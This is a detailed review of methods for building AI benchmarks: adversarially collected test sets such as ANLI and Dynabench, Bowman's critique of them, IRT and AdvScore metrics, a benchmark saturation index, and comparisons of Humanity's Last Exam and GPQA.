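Phang and colleagues had much less data on adversarial collection. They trained models on ordinary datasets and tested them on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, the question-answering data from *Beat the AI*. Only two of the adversaries behind these datasets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among their 18 models, and neither was one of the strongest. On ANLI's rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below it. Stronger models still tended to do better, and Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions.

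The results that Nie and colleagues published provide some further evidence. They trained three types of model on the same data, including the training examples from all three rounds of ANLI:

| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
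| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT, but by less than one point on the rounds written against RoBERTa. XLNet is behind RoBERTa on MultiNLI and round 1, but ahead on rounds 2 and 3. Its lead in round 2 could easily be chance, since the test had 1,000 items, but its 3.9-point lead in round 3, on 1,200 items, probably isn't. Later rounds were harder in general, which might shrink the differences between models but would not by itself reverse their order.

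Nie and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence that annotators found weaknesses common to a whole class of models. Kiela and colleagues add that ANLI results don't differ dramatically between models, so dependence on the adversary is "not necessarily a big problem yet". The low scores of all three models support both views. But the choice of adversary seems to affect scores enough to decide which of two close models ranks higher, and researchers use leaderboards to make such comparisons.

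### Bowman's stronger claim

By 2022 Bowman was making the argument more strongly. He gave an invited talk at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), which several Dynabench authors helped to organize or advise. He wrote in the abstract that it was "essentially impossible" to build usable static benchmarks through adversarial data collection. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman says that these tests measure neither the relative nor the absolute ability of models.

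The claim about relative ability rests on the patterns that Phang and colleagues found, which Bowman calls ranking artifacts. The claim about absolute ability follows logically. If a model makes any errors, a builder can assemble a test from only the questions it got wrong, and the model will score 0%. Similar models will also score badly, however capable they are.

A test could also be made of one person's failures. Bowman (2021) observes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that even a careful, well-qualified annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority on a debatable example. In the first section's example of disputed items, a single person scores 92% on average. From 10,000 such items, a builder could make a test of the about 800 that person got wrong, and the person's score on it would be zero. A model's score of zero on a test built this way therefore can't establish that the model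 lacks the skill.

Each confirmed error is still a real error, but the test set doesn't record how rare the errors were. Dynabench's validated model error rate can preserve this information, because its denominator includes examples that did not fool the model. Bowman and Dahl likewise approve of adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. They would hold these periodically and use an ordinary benchmark in between.

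Bowman worries that readers will mistake adversarial scores for general ones. This is a form of underclaiming, which means implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. He found papers that cite ANLI without mentioning how its examples were chosen, including one that cites it to claim that language models ignore negation. In Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues cite GPT-3's near-chance score on ANLI as evidence that models are far from human performance, but the score alone can't support that comparison.

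Bowman expects it to backfire if researchers stress the weaknesses of language models in the hope of discouraging companies from deploying harmful ones. A company that sees its system working well will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Understating what models can do also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems. Bowman proposes that a report of a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

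In the talk, Bowman still endorses adversarial collection for producing training data, analyzing how models fail and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. He also recommends it for discovering which phenomena a test should cover. Test builders would then hire careful workers to write a representative sample of those phenomena and validate it thoroughly. Test builders could also use unqualified people as the adversary instead of a model, as in the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY.

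### Using several adversaries

The benefit of using several adversaries, like the pair in Kiela and colleagues' fourth NLI round, depends on the rule for selecting examples. In the earlier example, no item qualifies if both models must fail. If one failure is enough, the test has 200 items and both models score 50%, so it correctly rates them as equal. In general, removing only the items that every model in a group gets right lowers each model's number of correct answers by the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

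A new model still has an advantage. If a third model is also 90% accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the other two, it will score about 90% on those 200 items. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for future models. They assume a varied group of good models is a reasonable approximation, but offer no guarantee.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this type in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. From 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan, they kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with six models and tested the one they had left out. Across six such trials, the omitted models ranked as they had on the full set, except that two models less than a point apart swapped places. This filter preserved rankings much better than the one applied to MultiNLI, which scrambled them. The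 difference suggests that a varied group of models and a mild filter help.

Huang and colleagues also report almost no bias for or against average models, but their figures show a bias in favor of newcomers. Llama 3.3 70B was about 8 points below the average of the other six models on the full set, but only 1.8 points below it on the questions those six had selected. Qwen3.8-27B, which never took part in any selection, went from 1.2 points below the group's average to 1.1 points above it. All seven models tested as newcomers did better relative to the group on the selected questions than on the full set.

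Other builders check for bias by comparing the models that helped select the data with models that didn't. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, includes such a comparison. This method is less informative than leaving models out, because the two groups may differ in ability.

### Keeping old rounds and ordinary tests

Kiela and colleagues would keep old rounds alongside good static test sets. The old rounds even out the disadvantage among models that served as adversaries. If one round targets the first model in the example and another targets the second, each model averages 50%. But a model that was never an adversary keeps its advantage.

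Adding ordinary test sets restores the skills that selection removed, if those sets cover them. But averaging the two kinds of score would carry the bias into the average. With equal weights, the first model would average 45% across the ordinary test and the test made of its own errors, while the second would average 95%. Publishing the scores separately avoids this. Readers then have to use the ordinary test to compare the models' general ability, which works only if that test is not saturated.

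### Measuring whether a test is fair

Some researchers have tried to measure these problems with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates each test taker's skill, each item's difficulty, and each item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill.

*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021), which Bowman also co-authored, applied item response theory to 18 models and 29 datasets. HellaSwag was among the three datasets that best separated strong models, although its builders had used adversarial filtering. Since Vania and colleagues estimated one skill scale from all 29 datasets, items that rewarded models for being different rather than better should have had low discrimination. So filtering doesn't always ruin a ranking, and "essentially impossible" looks too strong.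 ANLI had many difficult examples but only moderate discrimination. The study did not check whether any of the datasets measured the intended skill.

AdvScore, from Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, brings in human answers. For each question, it combines three quantities:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is a skilled person's estimated chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The penalty δ measures how much the estimated chances vary among expert humans, and κ is a bonus for discrimination. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores. Sung and colleagues compared four adversarial datasets using 9,347 human responses and ten models' predictions. AdvQA scored 0.31, TrickMe 0.13, FM2 −0.07 and Bamboogle −0.21. A negative score means the questions were easier for models than for people. Sung and colleagues built AdvQA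 themselves and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScore.

The metric can show when a supposedly adversarial dataset is no longer harder for models than for people. Its penalty for disputed questions is mild, removing at most a third of a question's score, because δ can't exceed 0.5. The metric is also expensive, since it needs answers from experts. It doesn't correct for how the questions were selected, either. People can outscore an equally able model on questions chosen because the model got them wrong, just as the second model outscored the first. A fair comparison of their general ability would need questions chosen without regard to either side's errors.

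## Whether either approach keeps benchmarks from saturating

A benchmark that meets Bowman and Dahl's criteria should stay useful for a long time, because it has enough items to detect small differences between strong systems. Kiela and colleagues hoped that adversarial examples would stay useful longer than ordinary ones, because they are harder for models. The broadest evidence on which benchmarks last comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which compared 60 text benchmarks.

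### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues took the scores of the five best models on each benchmark and calculated an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and n is the number of test items. R is the gap between the two scores in standard errors. S is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

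An ordinary standard error would divide by n instead of √n. The square root is meant to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. With 10,000 items, SE is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and S is about 0.82. With 1,000,000 items, SE is 1.4 points, R is 1.43 and S is about 0.13.

The square root makes a high saturation rating easy to reach. On 10,000 items, the ordinary standard error of that two-point gap is 0.44 points, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors wide and almost certainly real, yet the index rates the benchmark as highly saturated. The table shows the same effect in five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss in detail. Its last column gives each gap in ordinary standard errors, where anything above 1.96 would usually count as significant.

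| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, counts as highly saturated on the index, although its first- and fifth-ranked models differ by nearly three ordinary standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with n in place of √n, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

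The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues' definition requires the top models to be near the ceiling, but the index treats the best model's score as the ceiling, so any group of tied top models meets this requirement. LiveBench's leaders were tied at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model could make such a benchmark informative again.

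### Large, expert-written and private tests

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the very high category. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, which fits Bowman and Dahl's demand for statistical power. But the formula guarantees part of this result, because R² becomes ten times larger when the test becomes 100 times larger and the scores stay the same, as in the example above. Larger tests do detect smaller gaps, but that follows from statistics, and the correlation adds little independent evidence.

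Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. This is encouraging for Bowman and Dahl, who wanted experts to correct and extend crowdsourced data. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and that some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after years of use. The 60 benchmarks span several kinds of curation and nearly ten years, so each of these comparisons involves few benchmarks.

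The effect of age is itself modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. (Test size was the other.)

Forty of the benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or test items that had leaked into training data, and these were more saturated than the rest. Models may have exploited the faults. But the faulty benchmarks were also about 20 months older on average, so researchers had more time to find faults in them.

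Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test sets private. Only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could have missed all but a very large effect. That sample is too small to support the abstract's firm claim that public test data do not affect resilience.

Akhtar and colleagues write that adversarial or dynamic data collection helps benchmarks resist saturation, and they give Dynabench as an example, but the remark is qualitative and Dynabench was not in their sample. Their figures for benchmarks with regularly renewed questions are discouraging, since LiveBench scored 0.99 on their index and LiveCodeBench 0.77. Neither benchmark selects questions because they fool a model, so these figures do not test adversarial collection.

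### Adversarial NLI from 2020 to 2026

ANLI provides a more direct test. Nie and colleagues presented it as a moving target that annotators could keep making harder as models improved. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) cites the early finding that GPT-3 did "not much above chance" on it. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that GPT-3 scored between 33.9% and 35.4% on round 2, where guessing would give 33%, and that the larger model introduced in the paper reached at most 39.7%.

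By 2024 the best models were well above chance but far from the ceiling. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families, and none exceeded 70% on round 3. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published scores for eight language models and for versions of RoBERTa trained on NLI data:

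| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |

The large and small OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, differ by half a point on MultiNLI but by ten points on ANLI, so ANLI can still distinguish models that MultiNLI cannot. ANLI has done so for seven years, whereas SuperGLUE saturated in less than two.

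These scores probably understate what the best models of 2026 can do. Seven of the eight language models answered without reasoning first, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested none of the Claude models that lead some newer benchmarks. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, had the highest ANLI score, but it answered only the first 400 items of each task.

ANLI's longevity is also weaker evidence for Dynabench than it seems. Both the 2024 and the 2026 results come from the original three rounds, so they show that a fixed set of adversarial examples can stay difficult, but they provide little evidence about the benefit of collecting new rounds. Developers also had little reason to improve their ANLI scores, and a benchmark tends to last longer when few teams are trying to beat it. Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper for a large language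 model to report an NLI result.

ANLI's difficulty seems to come partly from having fewer artifacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test items, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for a person to label. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Some artifacts remain in ANLI, since a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 42% to 43% on it, compared with 54% on MultiNLI.

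It's less clear how much of the remaining error comes from disagreement about labels. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 items on which the largest Llama model's answer differed from the official MultiNLI label, and found at least some ambiguity in every one. They also used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of several thousand items. The most popular label differed from the official one for 32% of its MultiNLI items. Scoring the largest Llama model by the most popular labels raised its accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%.

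ChaosNLI does not cover ANLI, and its MultiNLI items are harder than average, so these figures do not apply directly to ANLI. ANLI could still have a similar problem, since its checkers did not have to be unanimous. Grok matched 77.9% of the labels, which suggests that a capable model would reject at most about 22% of them, and some of the mismatches are surely Grok's own mistakes.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the models on 368 new items, most of which two other language models wrote. Volunteers labeled the items, and the researchers kept only those where every label matched the intended one, though most items had only one volunteer. On the 148 items written to avoid known artifacts, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. So these models can draw simple inferences when nobody disputes the answer. Their errors on ANLI must come from harder reasoning, unfamiliar facts, doubtful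 labels or some mixture of these, and the two studies do not show how much each contributes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Two later benchmarks applied versions of the competing approaches to much harder material. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), contains 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects, screened against leading models. Most are short-answer, and about a quarter are multiple-choice. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract good questions.

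Each question was tested on several leading models before anyone could submit it. A short-answer question passed if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

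The first scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They were nearly right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives a record of 48.4% as of 12 February 2026. By August, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Developers report higher scores with tools, such as the 64.7% that AI Stats lists for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

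FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in a July 2025 audit cited by Phan and colleagues that about 30% of HLE's official chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions found 16 with incorrect or unphysical answers. That review covered only short-answer questions without images that needed several steps of reasoning, so its error rate may not hold for the rest of HLE.

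Screening probably contributed to this, because a question with a wrong official answer passes when the models answer correctly. Since fewer than one attempt in five passed, screening could have made wrong official answers about five times as common as among the attempts. The exact factor depends on how many attempts were revised versions of the same question. The expert review that followed evidently missed many of these errors.

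These errors also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If 16% of the physics answers are wrong, a perfect physicist would score about 84% on those questions. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with either audit. Models could therefore stop improving on HLE well before 100%, and a casual reader of the leaderboard would not know why.

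### GPQA

GPQA, which David Rein, Bowman and colleagues published in 2023, uses people instead of models to check that its questions are hard. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour spent. Experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect.

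The most widely used version, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The questions are therefore adversarially selected against non-experts, as in the QuALITY dataset that Bowman recommended in his talk. The selection used no model, so GPT-4's first score of 39% is easier to interpret than the first scores on HLE.

Requiring two experts to reach the official answer can filter out most questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 10% of official answers are wrong, and that each expert, working independently, chooses the official answer on 10% of those questions and on 70% of the sound ones. The rule then keeps 1% of the bad questions and 49% of the good ones, so only about 0.2% of the final set is bad. Real experts share misconceptions, which would raise that figure, but the rule still reduces the share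 of wrong answers, whereas screening against models increases it.

GPQA Diamond's later history is consistent with sound labels. Akhtar and colleagues recorded no documented quality problems for it. In April 2026, the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA listed Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9%, so at most about 8% of the official answers can be wrong, unless the model matched wrong answers by luck or memorization.

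The fifth-best model on that list scored 90.1%, three or four questions behind the leader. If the models differ on p(1 − p) of the items, the formula in the first section gives about 2,000 as the number of questions needed to detect that gap reliably. At this accuracy, GPQA Diamond can reliably detect only gaps of nearly six points or more. The leader has only eight points left to gain, so the benchmark was saturated within two and a half years.

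CodeSOTA also displays the experts' 65% beside these scores, but that figure comes from the broader set of questions and makes the models look far better than specialists. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both validating experts answered correctly, so their score on it is 100%.

### What the pair can show

HLE has saturated more slowly than GPQA Diamond. About 19 months after HLE's release, the best model in Artificial Analysis's tests scored 55.5%, whereas the best score on GPQA Diamond had reached 87.7% after about two years. GPQA Diamond's labels are better supported, however. The two benchmarks suggest that screening questions against models can keep scores low for a while but makes the labels somewhat less accurate, and that having experts answer the questions gives more accurate labels but doesn't prevent saturation.

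Two benchmarks cannot establish that the construction methods caused these differences. HLE has over 12 times as many questions as GPQA Diamond, and they cover far more subjects, which makes reviewers harder to find. Most HLE questions leave little room for guessing, while a model can get 25% on GPQA by choosing at random. The methods also overlap, since HLE used expert reviewers too and GPQA Diamond selected questions that people got wrong. Isolating the effect of screening by models would require comparing screened and unscreened questions from the same writers, with the same expert checks.

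### Mastery or a weak test

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is good news if a benchmark is valid, because it means models have learned the task. GPQA Diamond is fairly close to such a benchmark. Its official answers appear sound, and a model that scores over 90% can answer difficult multiple-choice science questions of this kind, though the score doesn't show that it can do a scientist's work. Phan and colleagues similarly warn that HLE tests structured academic problems, not open-ended research.

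On MATH-500, five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, but Akhtar and colleagues record evidence of contamination, so the scores alone don't show how much of the result is mathematical skill and how much is memory. Scores can also level off below 100% because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, have automatic checks that reject correct programs.

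MultiNLI has been saturated in both senses. BERT did well on it in 2019 while relying on the shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues exposed. In 2026, the OLMo models scored only a few points higher on MultiNLI than BERT's generation, but they also answered about 95% or more of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's artifact-free items correctly. Researchers needed a separate test to find out that the newer models could make inferences without the old shortcuts.
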